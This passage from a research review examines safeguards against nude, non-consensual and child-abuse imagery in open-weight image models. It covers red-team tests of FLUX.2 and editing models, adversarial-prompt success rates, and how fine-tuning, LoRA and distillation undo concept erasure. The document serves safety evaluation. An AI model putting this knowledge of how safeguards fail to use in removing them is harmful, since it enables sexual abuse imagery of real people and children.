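One of the team's experiments shows that a safeguard can easily miss part of a concept. When they trained only on the positions of the words that named the concept, the average attack success rate was 11.8%, compared with 1.1% for the final method, which trains on every position. The gap arises because a text encoder spreads each word's meaning across the positions of other words in the prompt, where the generator can pick it up.

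TEA also works on newer models, though less well. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. The researchers then moved the retrained encoders into FLUX.1-dev, an earlier Black Forest Labs model, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the images counted as successful attacks were false alarms. On one of the three prompt sets, NudeNet flagged 48.1% of the protected FLUX model's pictures, but LlavaGuard found sexual content or nudity in only 16.5% of them. The researchers inspected examples that NudeNet had flagged and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs.

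### Checking and blurring during generation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* that refusals help adversaries, who learn from each one that a prompt was blocked and can change the next just enough to get through. Their system always returns a picture. A small network compares the prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmful, the system generates a picture, finds the regions that contribute most to the picture's similarity to harmful content, and blurs them before the user sees it.

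On four existing prompt sets, the system cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet counted by 96.7% to 99.7%, compared with the unprotected model. ESD cut it by 64% to 85%. But in a separate test of the system's components, the complete system achieved a 92.8% reduction on a prompt set for which the paper's main results list 99.5%. According to Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, 14% to 24% of the adversarial prompts still produced harmful pictures, depending on the prompt set and the system's threshold.

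The paper's examples are also hard to reconcile with its method. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe some of the protected pictures as new compositions with fully clothed figures, but blurring part of an existing picture could not produce these.

Disciplined Diffusion is more like an outer filter than the other methods here, because it makes its decisions in separate networks and leaves the image generator unchanged. It is therefore better suited to a website than to an open-weight model. On a website, hiding the boundary from users might slow them down, but the researchers didn't test this, since they used ready-made prompts that weren't adapted to the system's output.

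### The outside test of FLUX.2

Most of this research concerns nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best evidence about a large, recent open-weight model comes from Black Forest Labs, which developed FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter model that generates images from text and edits uploaded ones. The company filtered the training data, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress NCII and CSAM in both generation and editing.

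The company hired Cinder, an outside firm, to attack the models before release. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of FLUX.2 [dev] and of the four smaller, related [klein] models, and ran the same evaluation on leading open-weight models from other developers. The evaluation's roughly 3,800 prompts included direct and disguised requests for forbidden pictures, some using text alone and some accompanied by one or more uploaded pictures.

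Human reviewers labelled the results. For NCII, they considered whether the person shown was undressed and still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features. They also recorded how a model had avoided a forbidden result, for example by ignoring the request or cropping the picture, and the company used this to improve the fine-tuning.

Black Forest Labs reports that the fine-tuning reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The five released models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The small [klein] models, which the company expects people to run most widely on their own computers, had the fewest. Further tests suggested that ordinary moderation could stop nearly all the remaining failures.

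This is good evidence that safety fine-tuning can make a big difference in a capable model. Comparing versions of the same model largely rules out differences in training data as the explanation, and human labelling avoids the errors of detectors such as NudeNet. The evidence also covers the most serious harms.

But the developer commissioned the test, chose what to publish and gave only relative results. Its chart shows each model's failure rate as a share of that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If that model failed on 60% of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its rate would fail on 6%, or about 228 prompts. If it failed on 6%, the better model would fail on about 23 prompts. Both results would fit the claim, but the difference would matter greatly to someone deciding whether to release the weights. The range of 77% to 98% is also wide, leaving anywhere from a fiftieth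 to nearly a quarter of the original failures.

It is also unclear how many of the test prompts were new to the model. Cinder tested successive versions, and the company used Cinder's findings to guide more fine-tuning before the final test. If the later tests reused prompts or followed similar patterns, some of the improvement may be specific to those prompts or patterns. The comparison between developers is also weaker because models that could do only one of the two tasks received only the prompts for that task. Cinder did not test whether the safeguards still work after the weights are changed.

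Black Forest Labs supplements fine-tuning with licence terms. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to add filters or review pictures manually, and the company says it may check known operators at random. Honest businesses will probably comply, but someone running the model at home to make illegal pictures is unlikely to follow the licence.

### Why editing a photograph is a different problem

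Many open-weight models don't even resist direct requests. Seven of the nine image-editing models in AI Forensics' test undressed the person in a picture when asked. The researchers chose the models behind the highest-ranked image editors among Hugging Face's free demonstrations on June 25, 2026 (Kurfürst, 2026, *Modely na Hugging Face svlékají ženy i děti bez jejich souhlasu*). Each model received the same short, undisguised request and an AI-generated picture, so the test harmed no real person.

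Testing one request on nine models is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it does show that several popular models had no effective safeguard against one of the most predictable kinds of misuse. FLUX.2's having a tenth as many failures as other open models is also less reassuring if many of those models barely resist misuse, although the two tests may not have covered the same models.

The demonstrations rarely made up for the models' weaknesses. AI Forensics used a language model to examine the source code of popular demonstrations for fourteen kinds of task. Only 3% of the demonstrations checked the images they produced, and none filtered prompts.

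Most of the safeguards in this section would do little against misuse of editing models, because they were designed for models that generate images from text alone. Everything in those images comes from the prompt and the model's own knowledge, so a developer can make it harder to produce NCII of a famous person by erasing the person's name from the model. Farashah and colleagues did this for ten celebrities at once, after which a face recogniser identified them in less than 1% of the pictures meant to show them. An editing model gets the face, body and pose from the uploaded photograph, so the user needn't name anyone, and the victim can be someone the model has never encountered. Most victims are apparently not famous, since Kurfürst reports that recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of the requests that AI Forensics recorded with its own non-working editors.

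The photograph also reaches the generator by a separate route, so retraining the text encoder changes how the model interprets the instruction but not the visual information it receives from the upload. The text may be the least informative part of the request, because whether an edit is harmful depends on how the finished picture differs from the original. For example, a request to put someone in a swimsuit could come from a clothing shop working with a paid model or from someone trying to humiliate a classmate.

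An editing model therefore needs uploaded images in its safety training to resist such requests. Some training examples must pair a photograph and a harmful instruction with a safe result, and others must teach the model to keep making harmless edits to photographs of people. Black Forest Labs reports fine-tuning against such attacks, and Cinder tested with single and multiple uploads. As with text-to-image generation, the model cannot check consent, so the only reliable rule is not to undress anyone, including adults who have agreed to it.

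### What testers may legally try

Testing whether a model can generate CSAM is legally dangerous because the test creates an illegal image if the safeguards fail. In the United States, the restrictions that stop developers from collecting this material to train a classifier can also apply to what a model generates during a test. Testers who avoid generating illegal images have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check separately whether a model generates adult nudity and ordinary scenes with children, or they can use a harmless stand-in, such as the children wearing glasses in Creţu and colleagues' experiment. Neither approach measures how often a determined user would succeed in generating CSAM.

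Black Forest Labs says that Cinder's labellers classified some outputs as potential CSAM but does not explain the legal arrangements for this work. Other researchers would need to know those arrangements to repeat it safely, so one of the most valuable parts of the evaluation is very hard to check.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill as a partial solution. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test models for this material, so that they could try to produce the illegal images under set conditions without committing an offence. Researchers without authorisation would still have to use stand-ins.

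## Do safeguards survive further training?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Most people who do have a harmless purpose, such as imitating a cartoon style, but they may weaken a safeguard without noticing. Others do it to remove the safeguard. A safeguard that survives harmless training may still fail against someone trying to remove it, so each case needs its own evidence. Cinder's evaluation of FLUX.2 did not test either case.

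### Why retraining is cheap

The layers of an image model store most of their weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number. A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$W$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix, $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is small. A 3,072 × 3,072 matrix holds 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ hold 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 numbers each, so training adjusts 98,304 numbers, about 1% as many as the full matrix holds.

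Multiplying $B$ by $A$ gives a full-sized matrix, so the adapter can change every weight in $W$, though only in a limited range of patterns. Training the adapter takes much less memory than training the whole model, but the computation doesn't fall by 99% because the computer still has to run the whole model. The finished adapter is a small file that people can share without copying the model. A hobbyist can therefore change a model that only a company could afford to train.

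### When harmless training weakens a safeguard

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven different methods, then fine-tuned the edited models on other pictures. After one of the methods, ESD, had erased 100 celebrities, a face classifier still recognised them in 14% of the pictures meant to show them. That figure rose to 95% after fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities. On prompts about violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, the unsafe rate of the ESD-edited model rose from 55% to 84% after fine-tuning.

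Fine-tuning barely changed the results for UCE, which calculates its edit directly. The erased celebrities appeared in less than 1% of pictures before and after fine-tuning, which is an excellent result. The share of unsafe pictures rose only from 65% to 67%, but this stability means little because UCE was already a weak safeguard against unsafe content.

Some erased objects also reappeared in response to prompts that didn't mention them. After the researchers erased cars from one model, it drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. An ordinary user could therefore get an unwanted picture by accident.

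In December 2024, Kim, Choi and colleagues published *Safety Alignment Backfires*, a fuller account of how suppressed nudity returns, along with a remedy. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with SDD, which trains the model to treat an unwanted concept like an empty prompt. They then fine-tuned the edited models on one of three sets of anime-style pictures: Pokémon characters, Naruto characters, or images from the illustration website Danbooru, which were closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The team checked all the training pictures by hand to make sure that none openly showed exposed body parts. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts, averaged over explicit and more innocent-looking prompts.

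| Safeguard and type of training | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, separate safety adapter | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
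| SDD, separate safety adapter | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The same training made the unprotected model slightly less likely to draw nudity (first row). The anime pictures were therefore not teaching nudity, and the increases in the protected models must come from damage to the safeguard. The damage was greatest with the Danbooru pictures, which most resembled what the team had erased.

Nudity also returned early in the training, before the models had learned the anime style. Kim and colleagues think that fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards their original values. For example, if a model uses one weight to draw both nudity and bare arms, and erasure has lowered that weight, fine-tuning on harmless pictures of bare arms will raise it again. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified linear model, in which some of the erased concept always returns if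 fine-tuning and erasure change the weights along any of the same directions.

The remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the two kinds of training apart. The developer trains the safeguard as one adapter, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, and detaches it. The new style then goes into a second adapter, $\Delta W_{\text{style}}$, trained on the original weights $W_0$. Finally, the developer adds both:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{style}}$$

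Since the safeguard is absent while the model learns the style, the training cannot undo it. This approach kept nudity below 9% in every case (see table), but it worked less well for other harmful content. With ESD, the share of pictures that Q16 classified as inappropriate rose from 41.4% to an average of 48.7%, compared with 66.6% when the team trained the new adapter with the safeguard attached.

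Modular LoRA suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company can reattach the safety adapter after fine-tuning. It doesn't protect against people who have the weights and don't want the adapter. Kim and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution.

### Which safeguards last longest

Later researchers confirmed the effect but found that it varies greatly between methods. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models protected by eleven erasure methods on everyday photographs and scored how well each safeguard held (higher is better). After full fine-tuning, RECE scored 0.980, UCE 0.942 and ESD 0.684. STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which were designed to resist adversarial prompts, scored 0.383 and 0.159. Resistance to such prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a safeguard will survive training, although RECE did fairly well at both.

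These scores are useful only for ranking the methods. The published formula for the score is $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in the harmfulness score, so an unchanged model would score 0.5. Another method, SalUn, started with an unsafe rate of about 0.2% and scored 0.726. The formula would put its later rate below zero, so the team can't have used exactly this formula.

Alam and colleagues also found that most of the stronger safeguards held better when the later training used LoRA. ESD's score rose to 0.950 and STEREO's to 0.923. These results largely agree with those of Kim and colleagues, although Kim's group reports that LoRA models lost more of their protection. In their worst case, the safeguard was itself a LoRA adapter. When they applied ESD by full fine-tuning and used LoRA only for the new style, the unsafe rate went from 9.2% to 8.9%. The LoRA runs in the later study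 were also much shorter, which probably explains part of the difference.

There is less evidence about newer models. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on Pokémon pictures, the share of its pictures containing artists' signatures rose from 3% to 25%, although the training set had no signatures. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), human raters judged 43 pictures from a safety-edited FLUX model to be safe. After fine-tuning, 12 of the 43 were no longer rated safe. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

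Filtering the data doesn't prevent this kind of loss either, since harmless fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate of Friedrich and colleagues' clean model from 16.6% to 25.3%.

### Making a model faster

Developers often retrain a finished model to make it faster. In few-step distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce in one to four steps what its "teacher" draws in several dozen. *Haste Makes Waste?* (October 2026) studies how this affects safety. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its published fast version, Turbo, and FLUX.1-dev with a fast version trained for the study. The table gives the share of pictures with nudity for 1,000 explicit prompts, first without a safeguard and then after applying each erasure method directly to each model. EraseAnything is a recent method designed for flow models.

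| Safeguard | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1-dev | Fast FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

The students were less safe than their teachers in every row, and EraseAnything gave Turbo almost no protection. The researchers also erased nudity from FLUX.1-dev before distilling it. The student was again less safe than the erased teacher, so some of the protection was lost during distillation. They couldn't repeat this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 because its distillation method needs too much computing power.

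Early in distillation, the weight updates for speed and for safety were almost unrelated, so two other causes are more likely than a direct conflict between them. The heavily distilled models reacted about two to five times as strongly to small changes in their weights or inputs, which makes them harder to edit cleanly. Distillation also distorts the signal that ESD relies on, which is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the concept.

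In the earlier ESD example, the original model predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, a difference of 0.6. Suppose a student learns to produce its teacher's guided prediction, at a guidance scale of 3.5, in a single prediction. Its prompted prediction becomes 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.6 = 2.3, and if its unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, the difference grows to 2.1. ESD then pushes the model 3.5 times as far as intended. In real models the difference also changes direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between Turbo's difference and its teacher's was only 0.30.

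The team's own method, DICE, still uses ESD's target but trains evenly across all noise levels, because the distortion is worst when the picture is mostly noise. It also penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions. DICE cut Turbo's nudity rate from 32.3% to 3.2% with little loss of quality, but a second detector still flagged 43% of the pictures, compared with 66% before. The fix is therefore promising but incomplete, and a developer who releases a fast version needs to test that version separately.

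DICE also withstood one attempt to undo it by further training. The researchers suggest that the fragility that makes erasure difficult in fast models also makes it hard to reverse, but one attack is weak evidence for this.

### Does filtering last longer than suppression?

Supporters of data filtering have good reason to expect it to survive further training better than supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. Those methods suppress toxic outputs but leave most of what the model has learned in its weights, so an attacker only has to recover it. If filtering kept the model from learning the content, the attacker has to find examples and train the model on them.

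The best evidence on whether safeguards survive further training comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained the filtered models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), which was more than ten times as much as models protected by fine-tuning resisted. Filtering didn't reduce the models' general abilities.

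This probably doesn't carry over to toxic images. O'Brien and colleagues also tested language models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and these didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering gives lasting protection against precise knowledge found in few documents, but not against general tendencies such as being offensive. Hateful or violent pictures seem closer to the second kind, since a model can often assemble them from harmless parts. Nudity is more like precise knowledge, but it isn't scarce, because lawful adult pictures are all over the web. The biology documents used for the retraining, by contrast, are part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

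The filtered language models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An image-editing model has the same weakness, because an uploaded photograph can supply content missing from its training data.

No published experiment appears to compare filtering and suppression directly in image models. Researchers would have to train one model on filtered data, suppress the same content in another, and measure how much retraining each needs to recover a harmless stand-in for the toxic content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) acknowledges that the link between filtering and resistance to harmful fine-tuning in diffusion models is not yet fully understood. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), in a discussion of image generators, cites O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that curating the data makes models harder to tamper with, but their study didn't cover image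 generators.

In the closest experiments on images, Creţu and colleagues found that filtering pictures of children out of the training data made no significant difference to what their models could produce after further training. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for toxic images, and raters were just as confident that the pictures showed one when the data had been filtered as when it had not. The filter missed some pictures of children, however, so the experiments tested current filters rather than a model that had never seen a child.

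Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, came closer to a model with no knowledge of the subject. They trained a model on about 9 million photographs after filtering out art, and found no paintings when they checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand. Their text encoder had learned only from text, so it couldn't add visual knowledge of art. They then trained LoRA adapters on the work of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each.

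The adaptation was enough for the model to imitate artists' styles. In a user study, participants judged that the adapted model matched an artist's style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 76% of comparisons when the latter was prompted with only the artist's name. The adapted model also performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own adapter, even though roughly a third of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images contained art. Prior training on art still helped somewhat, since a different method of copying styles worked much better on Stable Diffusion.

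Unsafe content may be harder to teach a filtered model than a painter's style. A style consists largely of colours and textures, which photographs also contain, whereas a model trained without images of naked bodies has to learn their anatomy. If unsafe content is just as easy to teach, filtering would delay a determined person very little. Ren and colleagues didn't test suppression either, so filtering could still be more durable than suppression.

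### Weights designed to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, proposed "immunizing" a model before its release. The defender simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on unwanted pictures, then changes the weights so that this fine-tuning works as badly as possible:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_\phi\;L(\theta,\phi)$$

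Here $\theta$ stands for the weights to be released, $\phi$ for the simulated attacker's changes and $L$ for the error on the unwanted pictures. The defender looks for weights that keep this error large even when the attacker tries to reduce it. The defender also has to preserve the model's ability to learn harmless things, so that people will still want to build on it.

Zheng and Yeh report that model immunization worked against three common ways of adapting a model. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) extends it to several concepts at once. *GIFT* (2025) reports better resistance than IMMA or ESD, including for sexual content.

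Independent tests have been much less favourable. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four methods protected models substantially less, and sometimes not at all, when the actual retraining differed from the retraining simulated in advance. The tests on image generators covered only artists' styles and didn't include GIFT. But the problem is probably general, because a defender can simulate only some of the ways in which someone else might retrain a model. Developers shouldn't count on immunization to make an otherwise risky release safe.

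### What people use in practice

People who want to generate prohibited images can often avoid new safeguards by using an older model or one that someone else has already modified. According to Partnership on AI, offenders still favoured versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that modified, "uncensored" models are widely available and, citing Thorn, that many models trained without CSAM filtering remain easy to obtain. The Internet Watch Foundation's rising count of AI-generated abuse images doesn't show how many came from retrained models.

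The evidence about adults is more direct. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined AI-made nude images and videos of real people on the forum 4chan. The main models were all open-weight, mostly the Stable Diffusion family for pictures and Alibaba's Wan for video. The study identifies models fine-tuned on specific people as a driving force behind the pictures. Once one person has trained such a model, many others can use it with no technical skill beyond installing it. Videos don't require this fine-tuning, because a video model can animate a single photograph of anyone.

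Filtering seems to affect which models people choose. *Video Deepfake Abuse* compared three generations of Stable Diffusion and found much less sexual use of version 2, whose developers had filtered its data. Filtering may have made version 2 harder to retrain, but a simpler explanation is that people who wanted sexual pictures had no reason to put effort into it while version 1.5 was still available.

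Wan's developers say they filtered all inappropriate content from its training data, but older models can't match its videos, so people had a reason to retrain it. In the 4chan study, Wan produced 61% of the celebrity videos and 71% of the videos of other people. In a sample of Reddit discussions, *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted 1.39 posts about sexual or similar uses of Wan for every post about other uses, compared with 0.58 for Grok, which runs on its owner's servers. Safeguards in the weights are therefore likely to matter most when a release offers something new, which is also when people have the strongest motive to remove them.

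## What the safeguards cost in quality, fairness and lawful use

Safeguards in a model's weights can also stop people from making lawful pictures, such as artistic nudes or images of bodies for medical textbooks. In 2022, a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for sexual images, argued that nobody restricts what people can paint with a brush, so nobody should restrict the new tools either. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes the dispute, which was also about how well a filtered model could draw ordinary people.

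### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, with LAION's detector, which estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." The company chose to remove sexual content rather than images of children.

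The filter was very strict. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the model card for the next version, the threshold was a 0.1 probability that an image was unsafe, so a holiday photograph that the detector rated 70% likely to be safe would have been deleted. Stability AI acknowledges in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings, wildlife and landscapes had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

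Whiddington reported in *A Top A.I. Art Generator’s Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* that many users called the changes censorship. Mostaque replied that anyone could fine-tune the model on sexual images. His reply addresses the artists' objection but weakens the child-protection argument for the changes, because an offender could do the same.

Stability AI released version 2.1 on December 7. It trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98, which removes only images the detector scores as almost certainly unsafe. The company reported better anatomy and hands, and said the filter still removed adult content. But according to the model card, the model may not generate faces and people properly.

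Users had also complained that version 2.0 no longer imitated artists they named, such as the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and was worse at drawing celebrities. Mostaque said the company had not filtered out any artists. It had replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on data with far fewer artists and celebrities. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, also distinguishes changing the encoder from filtering out artists, but thinks it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

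Version 2.1 partly tests this explanation. It kept the new encoder but loosened the filter, and its pictures of people improved, so the encoder alone probably didn't cause the poor anatomy. But version 2.1 was also trained for longer, which may account for some of the improvement.

Filtering barely reduced image quality in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, which removed far fewer images than Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter did. Most of the quality loss in Stable Diffusion 2.0 therefore probably came from its filter deleting harmless pictures of people.

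### How DALL·E 2's filter changed who appeared

A filter can also remove some groups of people more than others. OpenAI noticed this when it compared the two GLIDE models it had trained to test DALL·E 2's filter. When prompted for pictures of a CEO, the model trained on unfiltered data generated more men than women, and the one trained on filtered data generated almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. Its data may have shown women in sexualised ways more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifier may also have been biased, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent this.

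OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That change seems too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. The filter may have removed women more often from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance.

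OpenAI corrected the bias by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Let $p_u(x)$ be the frequency of a type of image $x$ in the unfiltered data and $p_f(x)$ its frequency in the filtered data. The weighted data matches the unfiltered data if

$$w(x)\,p_f(x)=p_u(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

These frequencies are hard to measure directly, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. It used equal numbers of images from each. Bayes' rule then gives

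$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)},\qquad \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}=w(x)$$

The weight is therefore the odds that the image came from the unfiltered set. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In OpenAI's example, half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The table starts with 100 of each.

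| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 (1/2) | 100 (1/2) |
| After filtering | 50 (2/3) | 25 (1/3) |
| Probability of "unfiltered" | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Weighted total | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Each dog image now counts twice as much as each cat image, which restores the balance. OpenAI describes this correction as doubling the training loss for every dog image.

The classifier used to weight the images must not be too accurate. Filtering raises each remaining image's share of the dataset by the same factor, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all these images the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognised only broad types of image.

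After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post gives the two words in the opposite order here, apparently by mistake.) This is a good result, although caption words are only a rough measure of what the model draws. Reweighting can't restore variety. If a filter removes nearly all pictures of female swimmers, reweighting can only give more weight to the few that remain.

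For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content. It did this partly to get more training data and partly to reduce the bias against drawing women. An early version mainly drew people who were white, young and female, and sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, especially of women. OpenAI didn't test whether the looser filters caused this. But results from the two models suggest that strict filtering can make women rarer in a model's pictures, and that loosening it leaves more images that sexualise women in the training data.

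Models can also have biases that their filters didn't cause. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with descriptions of people that left out details such as race or gender. All four tended to draw stereotypes, though the researchers had chosen the scenes because one of the models, Qwen-Image, drew stereotypes in them. To measure how much bias a filter adds, a developer needs to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one, as OpenAI did in its test.

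### How much quality erasure costs

Concept erasure can also damage ordinary pictures. *ActErase* (2026) compares FID scores, where lower is better, after several methods erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The original model scored 17.00. UCE and ESD raised the score slightly, to 17.52 and 18.23, but STEREO raised it to 25.96.

AdaVD, which changes the generation process instead of the weights, scored 163.12. That would mean its pictures barely resembled photographs. But *Uni-AdaVD*, a paper by AdaVD's developers, reports that AdaVD preserves unrelated content well, so *ActErase* may have tested it with unsuitable settings.

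A good FID doesn't show that a model still follows prompts, because FID is computed over the whole set of images, not for each image separately. Suppose a test has 500 prompts for cats and 500 for dogs, and the model draws a dog for every cat prompt and a cat for every dog prompt. Its FID could be excellent because the set still contains 500 of each. A low CLIPScore would reveal that mistake, but the score often doesn't reflect smaller ones, such as the wrong number of vases.

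*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed test called TIFA, which has about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions about what the pictures should show, such as how many dogs there are or what colour a bird's beak is. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated picture, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The table also gives the average attack success rate on five sets of prompts intended to produce nudity.

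| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with | Attack success rate | FID (lower is better) | TIFA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.6% | 17.23 | 76.3 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 74.8 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 71.6 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.69 | 69.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 63.1 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 62.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 60.1 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 75.4 |

DES, which retrains the text encoder, has a better FID than the original model but answers fewer of the questions correctly. Its score for prompts about food fell by 13 points, although the safeguard targets sexual content.

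Yousaf and colleagues think the damage occurs because retraining the encoder pushes the embeddings of different prompts closer together, which makes the prompts harder for the image generator to tell apart. They measured the spread $S$ of the embeddings $z_i$ of $B$ harmless prompts around their average $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2$$

DES reduced the spread to 0.80 times its original value. The formula squares the distances, so the embeddings were typically about 11% closer to their average. AdvUnlearn reduced the spread to 0.72 times the original, and TIFA fell further.

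The team's method, SAGE, adds two terms to DES's training loss. One penalises any reduction in the spread, and the other preserves the similarities between each prompt and its closest neighbours. Adding the first term alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. This supports the explanation better than the correlation between spread and quality does, because the team changed the spread and quality recovered. However, the team tested SAGE only on sexual content, and the main results come from an old model.

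Preference training can even improve a model's ability to follow prompts. Kumar and colleagues report in their abstract that SafeDiffusion-R1's GenEval score rose from 42.1 to 47.8 while its unsafe rate fell. But many of its training prompts covered the same skills that GenEval tests. The improvement therefore shows that a developer can compensate for a safeguard's effect on prompt-following, but the safeguard may still weaken it when used alone.

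### Losing similar concepts

Average scores can also hide damage to concepts that resemble the erased one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased concepts such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion and then prompted it for similar ones, such as "tiger". A classifier recognised the similar objects in 85% of the original model's pictures, but in only 64% to 66% after erasure with ESD, Receler, MACE or AdvUnlearn.

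UCE did much better, at 83%, but it was the least effective at erasing. The classifier still recognised the erased object in 42% of UCE's pictures, compared with 8% to 25% for the other methods. The gap was even wider for artists, with recognition of similar artists' styles falling from 69% to 61% with UCE and to 23% with Receler.

Even when an edited model drew the right thing, it often drew it badly, with misaligned body parts or cropped animals. Eleven people at the researchers' institution compared pictures from the original model with pictures from models edited by UCE or AdvUnlearn, and mostly preferred the originals.

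The obvious remedy is to give the erasure method a list of similar concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues tried this when erasing "cat", listing animals such as the tiger and the panther. Images of the preserved animals improved, though not to their original quality, and the more animals the researchers added, the more the model recovered its ability to generate cats. Some of the loss in quality therefore seems to come from features that the concepts share.

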